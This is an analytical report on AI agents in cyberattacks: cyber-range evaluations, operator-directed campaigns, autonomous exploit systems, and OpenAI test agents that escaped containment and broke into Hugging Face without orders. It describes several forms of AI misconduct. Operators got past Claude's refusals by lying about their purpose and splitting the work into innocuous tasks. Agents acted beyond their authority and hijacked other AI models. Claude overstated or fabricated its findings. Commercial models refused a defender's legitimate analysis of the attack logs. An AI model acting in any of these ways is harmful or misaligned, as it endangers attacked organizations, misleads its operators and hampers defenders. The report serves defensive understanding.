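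AISI removed the planted route from its newest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

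On an AISI cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the single best run, which cost $50. Both models also built their own tools and ran experiments to find a way in, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

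Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error in the test gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login, but they began roughly where an attacker who had already broken into the network would. The test is therefore good evidence that they can take over a well-built network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside.

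That may also explain an apparent conflict with Irregular, which found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, and AISI says its results support the rating. But Irregular and AISI probably meant different things by "hardened". A single, heavily protected product may offer no way in, whereas a network contains many machines and accounts, and an attacker already inside needs only one combination that works.

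### How fast the ability is growing

AISI converts its results on single tasks into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need, and the agent may take more or less time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and the horizon doubles every four months. A year contains 12 ÷ 4 = 3 doublings, so the horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight:

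1 hour × 2^(12/4) = 8 hours

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, then in a year they would go from tasks that take an expert an hour to tasks that take a full working day. This projection depends heavily on the doubling time, and four months is at the fast end of the estimates that AISI reports. The four-month estimate comes from AISI's analysis of software tasks timed by METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack. AISI's estimates from its own hacking tasks give longer doubling times.

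| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | One hour becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview | 4 months | 8 hours |
| METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 hours |
| AISI's hacking tasks, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 hours |
| AISI's hacking tasks, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 hours |

When AISI left out any one model, the 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, one hour would grow to between 5.3 and 7.6 hours in a year. The tasks are a bigger source of doubt, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six take an expert eight hours or more.

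Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI had capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in the collection takes 12 hours. At the four-month rate, horizons would grow from eight hours to more than 12 in under three months, so this way of measuring progress may soon stop working.

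### Defenders, alarms and unfamiliar networks

Most of these tests have no people actively defending the network. AISI's early ranges had none, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. A median run of 15 hours, let alone 42, would give an alert security team plenty of time to step in. Not every team responds that quickly. The July agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

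Booz Allen calls its network "live, defended". The network had intrusion-detection sensors, but the company describes using them to verify scores and doesn't mention anyone responding to their alerts. It also tested a more active defense that misleads attacking agents with decoys and other deceptions, and reports that this cut attackers' success by more than 95%. Booz Allen doesn't give the number of trials behind that figure. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it has its own decoy-based defense system, Guile, according to ExecutiveBiz.

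Irregular's evasion challenges come closest to testing whether an agent can avoid detection. The scores of roughly 50% on them are the best reason to doubt that success on an undefended test network would carry over to a defended one. AISI has said it is adding active defenses to its test networks.

Newer tests better measure how agents handle unfamiliar targets. An agent may already know about flaws in old software, and a planted route guarantees that there is something to find. FrontierCyber and Zero Energy have no planted route, and FrontierCyber uses current products, which reduces the chance that an agent already knows the flaws. Zero Energy is still smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. AISI plans to run the next version from two separate starting points, one outside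 the network and one with a foothold, which should remove the doubt that the setup error created.

Testers also switch off safeguards that ordinary customers can't. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 under ordinary prompting. So the scores overstate what someone with a normal account could do. They are more relevant to a developer's internal agents, like those in July, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

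Testing models without supporting software can also hold their scores down. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* stresses that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 in Booz Allen's ranking, with a score of 13 to Mythos's 80. It rivaled Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, a program that supplies hacking tools and keeps the model on task. A ranking of models without harnesses could badly mislead defenders about which ones to worry about.

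The tests also mostly measure one agent at a time. Researchers test separately whether an agent would attack unasked or could copy itself to other machines. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet some of the agents in the successful July attack on Hugging Face's network ran on it. The comparison is imperfect because most of the July agents used a different model and the target was different. But the July agents could also build on one another's discoveries, which an agent alone on a test network can't do.

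## Attacks that people ordered and AI agents carried out

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations. The company spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers wanted every break-in that Claude attempted for them, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without orders from anyone.

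### The espionage campaign of 2025

People chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. An operator entered a target, and a program the group had built split the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. Most of the tools were free software that penetration testers use every day. The operators got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and each job looked harmless by itself.

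From then on, the agents did most of the work. They surveyed the targets, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on one internal system after another, and sorted the copied data by its likely value as intelligence. They also kept records so that an operator could resume a campaign after a break or pass it to a colleague.

The operators returned to approve a few decisions: the change from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review.

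Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, but doesn't say whether the percentage refers to time, actions or decisions. In the two examples, the operators did between 1% and 14% of the work if it is measured by time, so the figure may slightly understate Claude's share. Their share of the important decisions was much larger, because Claude needed their approval at each major step.

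Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, though the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude hindered the attacks because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work, for example, or presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

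This account warrants caution because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could search for in their own records. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators did other work by hand or with another company's model, its figure of 80 to 90% would be too high. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used public catalog of attacks, matches Anthropic's details and adds no new evidence, so it isn't an independent check. It describes the group slightly more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

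In spring 2026, CSIS, the think tank that considers the fear of autonomous attacks misplaced, questioned whether the campaign was typical. It accepted that the campaign was significant, but it was one of the first confirmed cases and probably the work of a state-backed group. CSIS thought a breach of nine Mexican government agencies was more representative. In that breach, one capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and improve exploits faster, but directed every stage.

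### Spies, extortionists and a hacktivist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, bears on both doubts. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that the way of working Anthropic saw in 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Five of the hacking operations show how differently people divided the work with their agents.

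| Who ordered the attacks | What people decided | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Each target, and changes to the agents' standing instructions | Targeted more than 20 organizations, took mail from at least eight, and copied over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | General goals, such as getting data out of a company whose credentials they held | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and reached the data of about 200 organizations through one software company |
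| A Chinese-speaking espionage team | The kinds of organization to survey, and much of the work inside victims' networks | Targeted about 50 organizations and got into an education company and a retailer |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | The scope of the attack on each target | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Political parties, media and think tanks as targets | Gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

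The ShinyHunters affiliates gave their agents the most freedom inside a victim's network. An operator might give an agent a stolen credential and ask for whatever data it could reach, often without understanding how the victim's systems worked. The agents examined the systems, wrote their own programs and worked until they finished. In one attack, they did nearly all of the work and copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

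Some jobs ran with nobody watching. The Chinese-speaking team, which included two undergraduates, had 13 agents that collected public documents on a schedule. The Russian-speaking spies had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files. But people still chose the targets, decided how to make money from the attacks and judged the results. Anthropic also found that a person directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins, so an attack's autonomy is a poor guide to the damage it does.

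The Chinese-speaking team gave its agents the most freedom to choose targets. Its operators picked the sectors to survey, and the agents used each round's findings to expand the list for the next. The agents therefore had some choice of whom to examine, but the team carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China.

By 2026, attackers had also found ways to cope with unreliable models. The Russian-speaking criminal's agents automatically retested each finding to see whether it gave working access, and dropped the ones that failed. The hacktivist had agents vet findings from several different AI models. In 2025, fabricated results had slowed the operators down because people had to catch them. A false report of a working password is much less of a problem if another agent tests the password and discards it when it fails.

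This second account is easier to check than the first, because Anthropic published technical traces for several of the operations and other investigators had seen parts of some of them. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian-speaking spies used to reach travelers' devices. Readers can't tell from these cases how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found. None of the hackers used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the operations show what people could do with less capable ones.

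### An agent caught by a decoy

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec obtained the full instructions for a hacking agent with much broader orders. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks like a poorly protected system and records what attackers do. This one looked like an AI model left open to the internet, and the agent tried to use it as its own model.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools. The agent's tasks included scanning the internet for targets, breaking in, stealing databases and credentials, and installing software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' machines. The operator only has to provide a goal. Of the four degrees of human direction, this is the one in which a person gives a broad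 aim and the agent picks the targets.

Symantec has excellent evidence of how the agent was designed but little evidence of whether it succeeded. The honeypot didn't run the agent's tools, so the researchers never saw the agent complete an attack there. The figure of 100,000 actions is an upper limit, and nobody has shown that the agent came close to it. The honeypot also recorded more than 127,000 requests, but that total includes everyone who contacted it, from tens of thousands of different addresses.

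In a November investigation, Symantec researchers could see a real attack but not the instructions behind it. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes intruders who had already compromised a web server and were typing commands by hand, with mistakes. Security software stopped every malicious program they tried. The next day, long, error-free scripts arrived for almost two hours, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within minutes, the attackers were collecting credentials and moving to other machines.

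Symantec inferred from this change in style that AI had written the commands, which seems right. But a person could have asked a chatbot for each script and pasted it in, so the change doesn't show that an agent was running the attack. Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September, but "AI-assisted" could describe attacks run by a person or by an agent.

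### What Google means by fully automated

On November 16, Google reported a case that it believes went further than any of these. Its threat researchers had found a system they call exploit_agent on a server that attackers used to stage operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the case as a sign that hacking with agents has crossed a significant threshold.

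The system combines several AI agents and language models. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compares versions of widely used software from before and after a fix. A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and many organizations take days or months to install it. The system identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and uses it, all without human approval.

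Before those "fully automated" steps, someone had to install the system, connect it to AI models and start it. One file contains a note in Russian on where to enter the access keys for the models. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, a news story for The Hill, that Google places the current threat at "Stage 5" of its scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Such an attack could still have no human in the loop if the operator starts the system and then leaves it to run.

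The automation may also end earlier than the phrase suggests. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that the attacker had automated finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorized access (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). In the NCSC's terms, those steps take an attack as far as the breach. An intruder usually still has most of the profitable work to do after that. The researchers also found scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing backdoors, but Otto doesn't report whether the agents or a person ran them.

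Several attacks can each be the first of their kind because the claims are about different things. In July, before Google's claim, the security company Sysdig called JadePuffer the first end-to-end ransomware attack by an AI agent. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*, the agent stole credentials, took over a company's database and destroyed data. Sysdig could tell that a model was at work partly because the attack code contained the model's reasoning in plain language. JadePuffer got further into its victim's systems than exploit_agent is known to have gone. Google's "first" is mainly about the work before a break-in, since exploit_agent finds its own flaws and builds its own exploits.

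The operator probably chose what kinds of websites exploit_agent targeted. Data on the server pointed to French sites in media, entertainment and education, which Information Age takes as a sign that the operator was targeting them. A system that attacked every site running vulnerable software would probably have hit many countries and industries. The agents may have picked individual sites within those limits, but no published evidence shows whether they did.

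In August 2026, attackers used language models to compile target lists for a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations using an Australian print-management program. The models did only part of the target selection, because the choice of program had already limited the possible targets to its users.

Google hasn't named a group or a state behind exploit_agent. The Russian comments suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran it, but software is easily shared, so its author and operator may be different people. Otto doesn't give a number of victims. The system gives up stealth for speed, so investigators may yet find more of what it did.

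### How well the CSIS argument has held up

Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, CSIS published an analysis arguing that AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people, but that attackers weren't using it to invent new kinds of attack or letting it run attacks on its own. Google took a similar view that month. Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, quotes a Google executive on how attackers were using AI and adds that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely seen.

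The claim about familiar methods has held up very well. The attackers Anthropic described relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. Symantec reached the same conclusion about its agent. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, likewise said in a company statement quoted by Mancini that the new attacks don't rely on "groundbreaking methods". In November, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, still described AI mainly as magnifying traditional attacks.

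CSIS's claim that AI wasn't producing zero-days at scale is less well supported. By May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop. The Chinese-speaking team's agents later produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the team used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown flaws. These findings don't contradict CSIS's first claim, because an attack can use a familiar technique on a flaw that nobody knew about.

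Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count includes flaws that people found without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused. Automated exploit writing also produces many exploits that don't work. After the makers of a popular web programming language fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most failed, and AI had probably written them.

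CSIS also thought that capable mid-level attackers would gain the most, because beginners often can't spot a model's mistakes. The hacktivist's case counts against this view, since one person working alone built tools, broke into more than a dozen organizations and made a search engine for the stolen data. Other attackers automated retesting, which should also make it less important for an operator to recognize a bad result. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organized the AI's work rather than by their technical skill.

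The most outdated part of the argument is its description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational", since criminals and spies now leave agents to work for hours or days. But GAO calls agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input an emerging trend, and none of these investigations shows what share of all attacks they make up. The companies reporting these attacks also have products to sell. Google announced its findings alongside its own AI defense products, and Anthropic argues that the same abilities attackers use also make Claude crucial for defenders.

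CSIS was right that defenders should worry about cheaper versions of old attacks, but it treated autonomous attacks as a separate and more distant problem. In the 2026 cases, much of the savings came from autonomy. The ShinyHunters affiliates used ordinary stolen credentials, and they didn't need a new technique because their agents did the slow work of learning each victim's systems.

### Whose goals the agents served

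Where investigators could establish a motive, it was a familiar human one. The Russian-speaking spies wanted diplomats' mail and the designs of Ukrainian drones. The criminal who took 26 gigabytes from a victim hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The hacktivist published a service that let users search by name for people connected with a political movement. The motive behind exploit_agent is less certain, but a script on its server deleted rival attackers' backdoors, which suggests that the operator wanted sole access to the victims, perhaps to sell it.

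The agents did form instrumental goals, which served what a person had asked for. For example, an agent ordered to copy a company's data may decide that it first needs an administrator's password, even if its operator has never heard of the system that the password opens.

Some of those orders produce behavior that is easy to mistake for self-interest. The agent Symantec investigated takes over other people's AI models to run on and reinfects machines that it has lost. Its operator wanted somebody else to pay for the computing. The Russian-speaking criminal's agents switched to a victim's AI accounts as soon as they had stolen the keys, then attacked AI companies in search of an unreleased version of Claude because the criminal wanted a more capable model. Investigators know the operators' aims because Symantec captured the agent's instructions and Anthropic could see what the criminal had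 asked for. A victim normally has only a record of what the agent did, and someone watching only the network traffic might conclude that an AI was gathering computing power for itself and looking for a better model.

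## What speed changes

Breaking into a network takes time, and so does stopping a break-in. The intruder has to find a way in, work out where the valuable data is and get to it. The defender has to notice the intruder and then act. An attack succeeds if:

time to reach the objective < time to notice + time to respond

Suppose a thief working by hand needs six hours to get from Marlowe Freight's booking site to its customer database. Marlowe's IT contractor notices the break-in after three hours and takes two more to shut the thief out, an hour before the thief would have reached the database. If the thief uses an agent that needs only four hours, it reaches the database an hour before the contractor can shut it out, even though the agent does nothing new and Marlowe's defenses are no worse.

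Real attacks can partly succeed, since an intruder may take some of the data before the defender steps in. A faster response can still limit the damage.

### Which steps still wait for people

AI speeds up most of the attacker's work, such as learning how an unfamiliar system is laid out, writing exploits and trying something else when one fails. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, describes an attacker who used agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in under 10 hours. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research arm, estimates that this would have taken at least 10 days before AI. His estimate is a guess about a hypothetical attack, and his company sells defenses, but it is believable that AI made the attack faster.

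Defenders can use AI to notice attacks sooner. Responding to them is harder to speed up, because much of the response consists of decisions. Someone has to approve switching off a service that customers are using. Engineers test a fix before installing it, since a bad one can break the system. Lawyers may have to decide whom the company must notify, though that needn't delay shutting the intruder out.

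The attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 shows how much the response matters. The alert came early enough to protect the 956 stored secrets, but responders acted too late. According to OpenAI's timeline, the secrets were stolen two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and responders began stopping the test almost three hours after the theft.

### From first access to the last patch

Most of these times come from companies that investigate break-ins. CrowdStrike (2026) measured how quickly criminals spread through networks in 2025, and a later CrowdStrike report (2026) covers attacks on newly published flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The patching figure comes from Verizon's annual study of breaches, as described in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

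| Interval | Recent figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to spread through the network | 29 minutes on average for criminals; 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| First access to hand-off to a second criminal group | Median of 22 seconds, down from over 8 hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
| First access to detection | Median of 14 days; 122 days for espionage | Kutscher |
| Release of public exploit code to an attack | Within 48 hours in 88% of observed attacks on such flaws | CrowdStrike |
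| Release of a fix to the first attack | Mean of about −7 days | Kutscher |
| Detection of a flaw to complete patching | Median of 43 days, up from 32 | CyberScoop |

Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. They now often install the second group's software during the original break-in, which leaves almost nothing to hand over, so the 22-second figure isn't evidence of AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also reports that this arrangement appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

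The 29-minute average is more representative, and 65% faster than the year before. But it mostly measures criminals using conventional tools, who were already outpacing defenders in many cases before agents could run an attack. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

A negative time to exploit means attackers started using a flaw before the software's maker released a fix. A company that installs every fix on the day it comes out is still too late to stop those attacks. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull the mean below zero, even if attackers started using the others only after a fix was out.

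Defenders can act once a flaw is public, but they are often slow to fix it. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that a US government list identifies as under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. Comparing 48 hours with 43 days somewhat exaggerates the gap, since the figures cover different sets of flaws and a company may patch its most exposed machines first. Even so, many systems remain vulnerable for weeks after attackers have a working exploit.

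AI probably didn't cause most of this delay. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to slow patching than to AI. Verizon's data ends in October 2025. CrowdStrike also says the rush to exploit new flaws began before today's most capable models, though it expects them to shorten the time to exploitation further.

AI is finding flaws faster than people fix them, which makes the backlog worse. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), the security researcher Alex Stamos describes AI companies holding thousands of newly found flaws that they lack the capacity to verify or patch. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that some programs that accept reports of flaws have had to close because of backlogs. Better AI could write and test more of the fixes, but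 somebody would still have to install them on systems that can't easily go offline, such as a hospital's.

### One action every 22 seconds

The best-documented example of machine speed is the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. That period is just under 108 hours, or about 388,000 seconds:

388,000 seconds ÷ 17,600 actions ≈ 22 seconds per action

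The count includes two days of preparation elsewhere, so dividing it by only the two and a half days that the agents spent inside the company's systems wrongly gives an average of 12 seconds per action. Daily totals ranged from 1,130 actions on July 13 to 7,677 on July 11, the day the agents got in, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On July 11, they averaged one action every 11 seconds.

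A person could type a command every 22 seconds for a while, but couldn't keep that up for four and a half days or read the results at that pace. At one minute per action and eight hours a day, a person would need about 37 working days to complete 17,600 actions.

None of this shows how fast any one agent worked. The group averaged one recovered action every 22 seconds, a rate that one fast agent or hundreds of slow ones could produce. If the roughly 700 agents had divided those actions evenly, each would have taken 25, or about one every four hours. That average is no more realistic than the first, because some agents did far more than others and many weren't active for the whole period. The count also leaves out work the agents did elsewhere, since Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on one outside system that they used as a base.

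The group's rate matters more to a defender. Hugging Face's investigators thought a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. But the agents could test many more routes and replace each failed one almost at once, so they were more likely to find an ordinary mistake in the company's setup.

### Thirteen hours to take over, nine days to identify

The agents went from a first command to administrator access in under 13 hours, finishing by about 05:00 on Sunday, July 12. The last action Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 on Monday, so the agents had at least 33 more hours to use that access.

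Hugging Face hasn't published the hour it noticed them. Noticing and responding took about 58 hours in total, counting from 04:38 on Saturday, when one of its servers first disclosed internal files. In its disclosure, dated Thursday, July 16, the company said the detection happened "earlier this week". That suggests Monday, or Sunday at the earliest. If so, the company probably spent more of the 58 hours noticing than responding. The weekend may have slowed detection. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

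Hugging Face didn't learn whose agents they were until July 20, nine days after the intrusion began. It could cut them off without knowing this, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quotes OpenAI as confirming that Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the activity when the two companies connected. But Hugging Face could only lock the agents out. It couldn't stop the tests that produced them, which continued until July 19.

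One security expert, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, calls the 13-hour takeover a massive shift in what attackers can do, but calls the talk of rogue AI overblown. The speed alone doesn't prove such a shift. The criminals CrowdStrike tracked took 29 minutes on average to spread from their first machine, although reaching a second machine is far easier than taking over several clusters. The Hugging Face attack was new in that nobody was directing it, so it could continue through Saturday night without anyone staying up.

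### Whether fast attacks are easier to catch

Fast attacks tend to be noisy. The makers of exploit_agent, for example, appear to have given up stealth for speed. Each failed login or odd request gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face failed, and this noise probably helped the company detect the break-in. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in by connecting many weak signals.

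Hugging Face's investigators also found that the thousands of failures hid the route that worked. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organization, each early probe looked unremarkable by itself and fell below the company's threshold for escalation. Companies now run AI agents of their own, and the ordinary activity of these agents makes malicious activity harder to pick out. CrowdStrike found that AI agents set off two and a half times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity did.

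Not every automated attack is easy to detect. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and now runs the AI security company Armadin, told Otto that Armadin's agents can get past the security software on a company's computers in under an hour. That claim needs more evidence than an interview, because Mandia has a product to sell and the tests of GPT-6 Astra found it much weaker at evasion than at breaking in.

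Decoys are a promising defense against fast agents. The SANS Institute recommends planting fake accounts, credentials and systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. A decoy slows the attack by wasting the agent's time. It also helps defenders notice the attack sooner, since no legitimate user has a reason to touch it. An agent that tries everything it finds is more likely to run into one. Booz Allen's test of decoys had impressive results, though the company sells them.

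Speed is much less useful to an attacker who wants to stay in a network. In Mandiant's investigations, spies went undetected for a median of 122 days, and one backdoor that spies used remained in some networks for nearly 400 days. Someone who plans to read a ministry's mail for a year gains little by reaching the mail server in one hour instead of ten, and has a lot to lose by setting off an alarm.

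Spies do hurry to get in, however. CrowdStrike saw two groups linked to China attack within 24 hours after a serious flaw was disclosed, and activity linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after another was disclosed. Spies may need to be fast until they have access and patient afterwards. Criminals who steal data or lock files for ransom benefit from speed throughout, because they can finish before anyone responds.

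### When the defender's AI refuses to help

Defenders can automate too. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the attacking agents' logs, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The speed mattered because a company can't cancel stolen credentials until it knows which ones the intruder has.

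Hugging Face did this work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after commercial models had refused it. Fortune reports that those models included Anthropic's Opus. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face avoid sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

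Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may make them less safe, because they held back the defender while the attacker had none. The complaint is fair, but ordinary criminals can't switch off a commercial model's safeguards as OpenAI did for its test. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It hasn't said how long the refusals delayed its response, and there is no evidence that the delay let the agents stay longer.

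Providers could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders access to less restricted models, as OpenAI has since done with GPT-6 Cyber. The SANS Institute thinks it is safer to have a tested open-weight model ready before an attack than to rely on a provider granting an exception during one. But open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, and perhaps at analyzing attacks too. GLM-5.2 was good enough in July, but attackers can also download it.

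Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because its business is hosting and running AI models. It had the hardware and staff to set one up during an emergency. Marlowe Freight would first have to notice on a Saturday that it had been hacked, and then hire someone to set up a model.

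## What scale changes

Speed matters only after an attacker has chosen a victim. Most companies have never had a skilled intruder study their systems, because such intruders were scarce. A criminal with AI agents can add another intruder by starting another copy, which changes which victims are worth attacking.

### Why attackers left most people alone

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley points out that most people can't have an attacker who will try everything against them until something works, although security advice often assumes they do. When two billion people used the internet, they would have outnumbered even two million attackers by a thousand to one. Most users ignored most of the advice and came to no regular harm.

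Herley explains this by how an attack's cost grows with the number of victims. Sending a fraudulent email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, so such attacks reach almost everyone. They are easy to notice, though, and work only on people who share a weakness. An attacker who has to study each victim spends about twice as much on two as on one, and so needs victims who are worth more than average. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, so such an attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone.

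Governments ran short of skilled people too. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. It gives this as one reason cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* says Russian operations became cruder within weeks of the invasion, once the initial technical resources had run out.

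Training another human expert takes years, but a new copy of an agent starts out as skilled as the first. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes an example of what this allows in fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which conversed with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio still hired people for live video calls, but it no longer needed a person behind each conversation.

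### The attacker's sum

For an attacker who wants money, a target is worth attacking if:

chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

The cost of an attempt includes finding the victim, breaking in and turning access into money. As an example with invented figures, suppose a gang is considering a large bank and a small clinic as targets, and agents then cut that cost a hundredfold.

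| | Large bank | Small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from success | $10,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 10% |
| Average gain per attempt | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of an attempt by skilled people | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Average profit | $50,000 | −$18,000 |
| Cost of an attempt by agents | $500 | $200 |
| Average profit | $99,500 | $1,800 |

At the old prices, only the bank is worth attacking, but at the new ones the clinic is profitable too. A gang with time for only one attack would still choose the bank, but with agents it can attack the bank and every clinic it can find. Attacking a thousand clinics would cost $200,000 and produce about 100 successes, worth $2 million in total.

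The same sum shows how good a defense has to be. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the share of attempts that a defender must block before attacking stops paying:

share to block = 1 − (cost of the attempt ÷ gain from success)

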